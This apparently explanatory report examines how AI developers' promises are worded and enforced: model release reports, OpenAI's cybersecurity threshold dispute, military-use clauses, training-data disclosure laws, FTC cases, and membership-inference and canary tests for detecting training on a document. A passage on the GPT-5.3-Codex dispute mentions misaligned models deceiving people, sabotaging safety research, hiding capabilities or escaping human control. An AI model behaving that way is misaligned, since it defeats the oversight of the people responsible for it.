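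- Under a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, developers commit to "publicly report" advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
- At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google made similar promises and added transparency about its risk assessments.

Google said the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to gather feedback, and that it would publish the card when this model became generally available. This makes some sense, because the model may change before its full launch, which would make a report on the early version out of date.

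But a report is meant to tell people about risks, and those risks begin when people can use the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon gets the same answer whether or not Google labels the model "experimental". A Google spokesperson also undermined this defence by telling Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", which implies that Google had since released it.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) quotes the White House promise as covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When more companies signed that September, the comparison changed to the company's own most advanced model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes 2.5 Pro as "our most capable model yet" and claims the best performance on leading coding and reasoning tests, so the promise probably covered it under either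 standard.

Google has a stronger defence under the G7 clause, which has no deadline. It published a model card in mid-April and a full technical report on 17 June, twelve weeks after the release. If "publicly report" means "report eventually", Google kept that promise. It is much less clear that a report published so long after the release serves the code's stated purpose of increasing accountability.

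### OpenAI's "High" threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The dispute that followed was about the conditions for deployment, not whether OpenAI had deployed the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company was "treating" the model as High without definitive evidence that it reached the threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI added measures such as automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

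The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also requires a model with High cybersecurity risk to have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The group alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing the model without these safeguards, and thereby broke a California law on AI safety.

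OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded to Fortune that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability.

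OpenAI's rule is a reasonable way to manage risk, because a model that can find security flaws but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to escape human control than one that can do both. But OpenAI's admission that the framework was ambiguous weakens its case that the framework already contained the rule. OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that announced the model, so nobody who had relied on the framework could have known about it beforehand.

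The clarified rule also needs a definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks". This is consistent with OpenAI's position, because a programming task that lasts several hours under a user's supervision differs from weeks of independent work. But without a stated boundary, an outsider can't tell how long a task must be before the safeguards become mandatory.

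### Access before release

Some commitments promise access to a model instead of a report about it. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. "Up to" sets no minimum, so one day's access would fit the description. "Access" could mean talking to the finished chatbot, testing a version without its safeguards, or inspecting the weights. The last two could reveal dangers that talking to the chatbot would not.

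The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, and if it is one, the word "voluntary" is as unclear as "access".

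Outsiders can't settle these questions because, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, the public can't tell which models the government has tested, what kind of access it had, or what would happen if it found a danger. The public would therefore learn very little from a company's truthful announcement that it had given the government access.

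In September, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic has made a more specific promise, to let independent evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Amodei writes that this work has begun. Such access goes well beyond talking to a finished model, but how far depends on which employees are the standard. Under Anthropic's current policy, at least 200 employees receive unredacted risk reports, while other staff with regular clearance receive versions with some material removed. Evaluators with the same access as either group could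 be described as having employee-like access.

### Military "use"

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. The department wanted "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI published parts of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added a stronger surveillance clause a few days later.

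| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Use in general | Permitted, apart from the two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |

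Each clause has a qualifier that could decide a real case. Anthropic's exception covers only "mass" surveillance. If an agency used Claude to track 300 people who had attended a protest, Anthropic and the agency could disagree about whether that was "mass" surveillance. OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger in this respect because it has no such limit.

However, OpenAI's clause covers only "intentional" surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes the movements of fifty Americans. The analyst didn't set out to monitor them, so the department could say it had kept the agreement. To check this, an investigator would need evidence of the analyst's purpose as well as a record of what the model did.

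"Lawful" makes a promise depend on rules outside the contract. Anthropic objected that American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of almost anyone's life. OpenAI's amendment partly addresses this objection by recording the department's understanding that the clause prohibits deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data.

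The weapons clauses differ more. Anthropic's exception would apply even if the law allowed fully autonomous weapons, although "fully" is open to dispute. A drone that chooses its own target but gives a soldier ten seconds to cancel the strike might not count as fully autonomous. OpenAI's clause applies only where existing rules already require human control, so it doesn't forbid a weapon that those rules allow to act alone. The department's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve every strike.

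OpenAI answers that its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department couldn't loosen the limits by changing its own policy. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud and doesn't install them on weapons. The cloud-only restriction is easier to verify than a rule about what the models are used for, because OpenAI would know if it had handed over a copy of the weights. However, a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon connected to it.

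Outsiders can compare the wording of these clauses but can't observe the conduct they govern, because the agreements cover work on classified networks. Neither the public nor most of the companies' employees can see what the military asks a model to do there.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well companies had kept eight commitments on safety before release, security and public trust. Fifteen companies made these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined later. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

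OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection that met their criteria. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score the same as a company that left them unprotected. OpenAI's 83% has a similar limit, because it is based on what the company disclosed, and disclosures can be incomplete or wrong.

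Companies have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. But secrecy can't fully explain the scores of zero, because five companies disclosed enough to score above zero on the same commitment.

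## How do laws define these words, and who enforces the promises?

California and the European Union have both defined "training" in law, but only for rules on what developers must publish about their data. Neither definition binds a court deciding what a company meant by "We do not train on your documents." The definitions are still worth comparing because they differ on what counts as training.

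California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the training data for any generative AI system that Californians can use. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer".

The EU's AI Act defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters", which in a chatbot means adjusting weights. The Act separately defines validation data, which developers use to tune settings the model doesn't learn; testing data, which they use to check the system before release; and input data, from which the system produces an output. Unlike California's law, the Act therefore doesn't treat testing as part of training.

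The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning.

### The memo under each definition

| What the company does with the memo | AB 2013 | AI Act's definition of training data | EU template |
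|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes its chatbot on it | Training | Training data | Covered, though perhaps not as user data |
| Compares three candidate chatbots on it | Training, because testing counts | Testing or validation data | Probably not covered |
| Retrieves it to answer a question | Probably not training | Input data | Left out, unless the model "actively learns" from it |
| Trains a model on another model's answers about it | The answers count; the memo arguably doesn't | The answers are training data; the memo isn't | Covers the answers and asks which model wrote them |

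The template's section on user data leaves out "customer data to fine-tune models for specific purposes". The Commission probably had in mind a bank that pays a provider to adapt a model to the bank's own records. But the exclusion isn't limited to models that only the customer uses. A provider that fine-tuned a public legal assistant on law firms' memos could argue that legal work is a specific purpose and leave the memos out of that section. The memos might still have to appear in the template's section for data that doesn't fit its other categories.

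California's AB 2013 counts testing as training, so a company that compares candidate chatbots on customers' chats has trained on those chats under the statute, even though no weights changed. The company might have to list the chats in its public summary even if it truthfully states in its contract that it doesn't train on them, in the ordinary sense of the word. The statute's definitions apply only "for purposes of this title", so they wouldn't decide a dispute over the contract. But a customer could cite them as evidence that the broad reading of "train" is reasonable.

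Neither disclosure rule clearly covers a company that retrains a safety classifier on the memo. AB 2013 applies to generative systems and exempts those whose sole purpose is security and integrity. The EU template applies to general-purpose models. A classifier that only produces a score is neither generative nor general-purpose, although someone could argue under AB 2013 that it forms part of a generative "service".

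The Commission left out retrieval because the AI Act's text mentions only training. In a footnote it concedes that retrieved text may significantly influence a model's answers, and it invites providers to disclose such data voluntarily. It doesn't define "actively learns". A chatbot that saves a memory entry about the memo and draws on it next week has learned something in the everyday sense, but its weights haven't changed. The AI Act's definition favours the narrower reading, which would exclude the memory entry. The AI Preferences vocabulary avoids this problem by giving retrieval its own category.

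AB 2013 doesn't mention retrieval, but it requires a summary of the datasets used in developing a "system or service". Those datasets might include a collection of documents that a developer builds into a search product. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads "data" in the statute broadly, as any item used to train the system, but even that reading would cover a document that the system only looks up only if the document counted as training material.

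For distillation, California requires developers to disclose whether they used "synthetic data generation", which the law defines as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. If a model writes twenty questions and answers from the memo, the memo is plausibly the seed data. But the developer has to disclose only that it generated synthetic data, not what seed data it used. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), for example, lists "datasets generated using synthetic distilled data" among the company's sources.

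The EU template goes further by requiring a provider to name any general-purpose model on the market that generated its synthetic data, and to link to that model's own summary if there is one. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must describe those models' training data in general terms, if it knows what the data was and people need the information to exercise their rights. The Commission wanted to stop providers from using distillation to avoid the template's other questions. But the section on synthetic data doesn't cover the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, so a provider that had a model rewrite the memo in plainer English might call the result cleaned data.

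### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no dataset or model. Other developers may follow this example, since Goodwin (2026) expected many to base their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

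In its EU summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" to whether it trained the model on data from "user interactions with the AI model". It answers "Yes" to the next question, about its "other services or products", and gives ChatGPT and Codex as examples. Someone who stopped at the first answer would conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-6 Astra on chats.

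Both answers can be literally true. GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release, so any public users' chats in its training data would be with earlier models and would count as data from ChatGPT, a product. But the template's introduction to these questions describes interactions with the provider's "AI models and/or systems", in the plural, which suggests that the Commission wanted the first question to cover chats with any of the provider's models. OpenAI also writes that its summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI trains a later release on chats with GPT-6 Astra, the "No" will be wrong for that release on either reading.

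Under EU rules, AI providers are supposed to publish a summary of a model's training content no later than they release the model. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July 2026, three months after OpenAI put the model on the EU market and four days before the EU could start enforcing the rule.

OpenAI's dates are hard to reconcile. In California it says it began collecting data in about 2018, and its GPT-5.5 summary gives the same year for the start of crawling. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. It may have acquired an older archive that someone else had crawled, or it may have given the date of the pages instead of the date they were collected, but an outsider can't tell which.

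The summaries let an outsider trace some influence between models. OpenAI discloses that it used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.4 to generate data for GPT-5.5. So if OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on a consumer's memo, the memo could have influenced GPT-6 Astra in at least two ways, through the data GPT-5.4 generated for it and through GPT-5.5. But an outsider can't tell from the summaries whether the memo was in GPT-5.4's training data.

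*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a scoring system for these documents. It breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether a provider gave both its name and contact details. One researcher scored each check as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second verified the scores. The researchers used the scores to give two overall grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness (whether someone could act on the information).

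In January 2026, researchers found no training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents they found from other developers. The one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%. It omitted the section on user data and answered a question about public datasets by stating that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

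The researchers also deducted points for blank optional fields, so a provider with a low score may still have complied with the law. They had only the documents to go on, so they couldn't confirm that even a high-scoring summary was true.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the paper's authors work, continues the count on a public website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The site lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but for which it found none. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C, and both received a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small or open developers, which may have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

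The template asks for the domain names of the top 10% of crawled websites, ranked by amount of content crawled. OpenAI instead listed categories such as "legal and government resources". AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the providers it assessed had named the sites they crawled. The lab also objected to Microsoft's statement that it "may" take a certain step to filter out illegal content, because "may" leaves unclear whether Microsoft took that step.

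Even a complete list would probably omit a small magazine, because its site is unlikely to be in the top 10%. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a particular site, but providers don't have to do so.

### Deadlines, fines and a lawsuit

The EU's duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began. According to the Commission, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is already investigating compliance.

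However, the AI Office checks whether a provider has completed the template properly, "without performing a work-by-work assessment", so it won't look for the researcher's memo in a training dataset. It could fine a provider for leaving out its crawler's name, but it would probably never contact one about wrongly training on a single customer's memo. The customer would have to rely on other laws, such as those on copyright or data protection.

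AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition, and that the state justice department has requested money for that work.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law compels speech, forces the company to give away trade secrets and is too vague, partly because it does not define terms such as "dataset" and "data point". In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land (2026) reports that he found xAI's trade secret claims too general. He also noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

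xAI came closest on free speech. Bernal concluded that the law probably regulates commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than other speech, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win. The federal appeals court for the western states heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of 28 November the court hadn't ruled, so the law remained in effect.

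The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) told the appeals court that the summaries are "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison is fair for the kinds of data that go into a model, but a food label names the ingredients, which OpenAI's California summary barely does. The ruling could also affect rules that don't concern training data. Legal experts told Transformer, for its article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that a broad decision for xAI could undo other AI disclosure laws.

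### When a company leaves the word undefined

No disclosure law makes a company keep a promise about a customer's memo. In the US, enforcement depends largely on contract law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company intended to mislead.

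Under this test, the audience's impression of the word counts, whatever the company meant by it. If a claim has more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the misleading one. Suppose 1,000 customers read "We do not train on your documents", and 300 of them reasonably take it to cover every model the company builds. If the company then retrains a safety classifier on their memos, it has misled those 300, even though the other 700 read the promise more narrowly. Misleading a significant minority can be enough for the FTC.

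Ambiguity therefore counts against the company. So do exceptions in fine print, because accurate details further down may not correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's exception for flagged chats would be judged by whether ordinary users know about it when they rely on the opt-out setting. A promise to software developers, however, is judged by what developers would understand, and they may well know the difference between a chatbot and a classifier.

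FTC staff applied these principles to AI in *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* (2024). They warned companies against training on customers' data, "directly or through workarounds", after promising not to. Generating questions and answers from a memo and training on those looks like a workaround. The post is guidance, not a binding rule, but it suggests the staff wouldn't accept the narrowest reading of "train".

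The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC said that most users actually had it on by default and couldn't turn it off, and that Everalbum also used their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission.

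These orders reflect the fact that deleting a dataset doesn't undo training. They would be much harder to apply to a large language model. One customer's memo has a tiny effect on a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a regulator might hesitate to order the model's deletion. If the company had used that model to train several smaller ones, the FTC would have to decide whether those were also "developed" with the memo. When a case settles, no court rules on such questions.

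In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A subpoena can get the FTC internal documents that customers have no way to see, though it isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

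### False statements about safety

California covers statements about catastrophic risk in a separate law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they are following their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

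The rule doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Ambiguity helps the company here, because it can more easily show that its reading was reasonable if the framework has two plausible meanings. That would matter in a case like the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous. SB 53 also penalises large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks, and the good-faith exception doesn't cover those violations, but a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

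SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so use by a company's own employees doesn't count. Developers must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and limitations by the time they deploy it. If the law had applied when Google released its experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the label "experimental" alone wouldn't have exempted Google from this requirement. The definition does exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and Google might have argued that its release qualified because it said it wanted feedback. That argument would be hard to sustain for a model that the public could use for any purpose.

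### When being able to use the data is enough

In some privacy cases, a customer may not need to prove that a company trained on anything. California's wiretapping law, passed in 1967, prohibits outsiders from listening in on a conversation without the consent of everyone in it. When a business uses another company's AI to handle its calls or chats, courts must decide whether that company is an outsider or a tool, like a tape recorder the business owns.

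In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California treated a software vendor as a tool because it only recorded data for its client and wasn't alleged to have exploited the data for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court asked whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes, regardless of whether it did.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a court applied the capability test to AI. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies including Verizon and Hulu, where Google's software transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents. The court let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models. Google's promise not to train on the data without its business customers' permission didn't defeat the claim at that stage. Later in 2025,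 a judge ruled similarly in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case against a company whose AI assistant took phone orders for restaurants such as Domino's.

These rulings came early in the cases, when courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Judges still disagree about which test to apply. Plaintiffs have good reason to prefer the capability test, because a vendor's contracts and technical documentation may show what it can do with a call, while proof of what it did is usually in logs and datasets that only the vendor has.

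The test is harsh on a vendor that could have trained on the calls but never did. The vendor can improve its position by removing its ability to train on them, for instance by storing nothing or by encrypting recordings with keys that only the business holds. Even then, a plaintiff could argue that the vendor could still keep what was said by changing its software.

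## Can outsiders tell from a model's behaviour what it was trained on?

A customer who can't inspect a company's logs and datasets can still test its models. Membership inference is a way to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It relies on a model's tendency to give higher probability to text it was trained on.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested whether they could tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. The models sorted inputs into categories, and the researchers had built them with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset contained hospital discharge records, so learning that a person's record was in it would reveal that the person had been in hospital. Language models are harder to test because each text is a tiny part of their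 training data.

### The test statistic

The simplest test calculates the model's average loss on the text, the quantity that pretraining lowers:

ℓ = −(1/n) × Σ log p(t)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t. The tester chooses a threshold and flags any text whose loss is below it.

This confuses familiar text with predictable text. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss even in a model that never trained on it, and an original memo may have a high loss in a model that did. Stronger tests therefore use reference models, some trained with the text and some without it, and calculate a ratio:

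Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

The numerator of Λ measures how typical the target model's loss is among reference models trained on the text, and the denominator measures how typical it is among reference models that weren't. Suppose losses on the memo average 2.97 in the first group and 3.00 in the second, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both. If the target model's loss is 2.97, Λ is about 1.65. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was trained on the memo should raise that estimate only to about 62%.

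In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to run this test on a larger scale than before. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and they used 128 reference models for each test. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test scores a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

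When the models went through their training data once, as is common in large training runs, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise steadily with model size. For a model with 140 million weights, 713 of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as likeliest members really were in the training data. Guessing would have found about 500, so the test did better than chance, but it was wrong about almost three in ten of the texts it ranked highest. The test worked much better when the training data was repeated. AUC reached 0.797 when the same model went through its data ten times, and came close to 1 when it went through a much smaller dataset at least 13 times.

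AUC doesn't show how many real cases a test catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which the model processed it. The researchers matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the data, and re-ran a training stage of 50 billion tokens. The institute's own model had gone through the same stage without the inserted documents, so it was an almost perfect reference for comparison.

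When a document was new to the model, training on it once made each token in the document about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so training had a clear effect. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged would have been false alarms.

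A refined statistic raised the detection rate to 8.8%. The original statistic reached 16.5% with a separate threshold for each type of document, but that average combines 52% for short posts from question-and-answer sites with 5.5% for scientific papers. A 2,000-word memo is probably more like a paper. The detection rate was 79% for papers that the researchers inserted eight times, although that estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

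### Why earlier tests seemed to work better

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 without any reference models, but many of them compared training texts with unseen texts that also differed in other ways. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from 2023 onwards as unseen ones, so a test could score well by telling old articles from new ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers exposed this flaw with a classifier that only counted words. Without using the language model, the classifier identified 94.7% of the training texts at a 5% false-alarm rate, far more than the best membership test on that benchmark.

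For a fairer comparison, Wang, Wang and their co-workers took a copy of a model partway through training and compared texts it had already processed with texts still to come. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two sets should differ only by chance. None of the six tests the researchers ran could tell the two sets apart significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

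In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results from 18 tests on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They matched training and unseen texts by quality, date and vocabulary where they could. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and curated maths problems were the easiest texts to detect. When they deliberately used mismatched texts, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best average and guessing. Banaei and colleagues note that the matched texts could still differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the remaining success.

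| Study | Weights in the models | What the tester had | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 reference models | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | The target model only | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 billion to 32 billion | Mostly the target model only | 0.68 for the best tests, on average |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | The target model only | Up to 0.57 |
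| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | An almost perfect reference model | 0.77 |

### How often would a test accuse an innocent company?

A judge would want to know a test's false alarm rate, which is the probability that it would flag a text if the company had trained the same model on everything except that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model. To estimate it, the tester would have to train such models repeatedly. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford the computing power if they did.

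Researchers have tried several substitutes. They can use texts published after the company collected its data, but those differ in topic and style from earlier texts, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed. They can use only texts from just before and just after the collection date, but there are few of these, and the date the company gives may be wrong. An author can also compare a published text with unpublished drafts.

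Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can't show that a model was trained on the text, because the model may have learned the published details from other sources. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A company then removes every excerpt of her books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia. Its model will still assign a higher probability to a passage about Harry Potter than to the same passage about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books.

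Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Training a model on scientific papers also raised the probability it assigned to other papers that they had never inserted into its training data, and this increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper. When they compared 13 uninserted papers with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

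The same experiment shows that a statistical test can detect training when the comparison is fair. With proper matching, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an older public version of the model. But outsiders can build a close reference model only if the developer publishes its data and methods. For closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, the objection by Zhang and colleagues still applies.

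It can also be unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text, while a text the model never trained on may overlap heavily with one it did train on. If a company trains a model on twenty questions and answers about the memo instead of the memo itself, a perfect test for the memo's exact text should come back negative.

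### Planting random strings

A tester can avoid guessing the false alarm rate by randomly choosing which canary to plant. A canary is a unique random text placed in data so that testers can detect it later in a model or an answer. For instance, before publishing an article, a magazine could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random, hide it in the page's code, and keep the other 999 secret. After the company releases a model, the magazine could calculate the model's loss on all 1,000 strings.

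If the model never trained on the planted string, only the random draw distinguishes that string from the others. The string then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, however oddly the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with N candidates, such a string has a probability of at most k/N of ranking among the k lowest losses. This holds only if the string was chosen at random and did not influence anything else the model trained on. A meaningless string that no human reader notices is unlikely to influence other web pages.

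One canary gives limited evidence, so the magazine might plant 20 in different articles, each drawn independently from its own list of 1,000. It decides in advance to count how many rank in the lowest 5% of losses, the "top 5%". Without training, it should expect one. The probability of six or more is

Σ C(20, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(20−j), for j from 6 to 20,

which is about 0.0003, or roughly 1 in 3,000. C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j canaries out of 20. The magazine has to fix the rule before it looks at the ranks, because trying several rules gives it several chances to succeed by luck.

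Even a convincing test result doesn't show how a canary string reached the model. Another site may have copied the article containing the string, and the company may have collected that copy. Putting the canary in a private memo leaves fewer possible routes, since the string should exist nowhere else unless someone leaked it.

Canaries can also fail to reach the model's weights. A company that filters out gibberish before training would probably remove them, and Anthropic's practice of randomising certain sequences might scramble a numeric identifier. A data watermark is harder to filter out. A secret random key divides a language model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model writes or rewrites the text using slightly more green words than it otherwise would. If a later model also uses too many green words, it probably trained on the marked text. According to Zhang and colleagues,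 researchers have detected these watermarks reliably when as little as 5% of the training text carried the mark. A single customer's text could make up that share of many fine-tuning datasets, but no single customer supplies 5% of the text in pretraining.

### What does silence prove?

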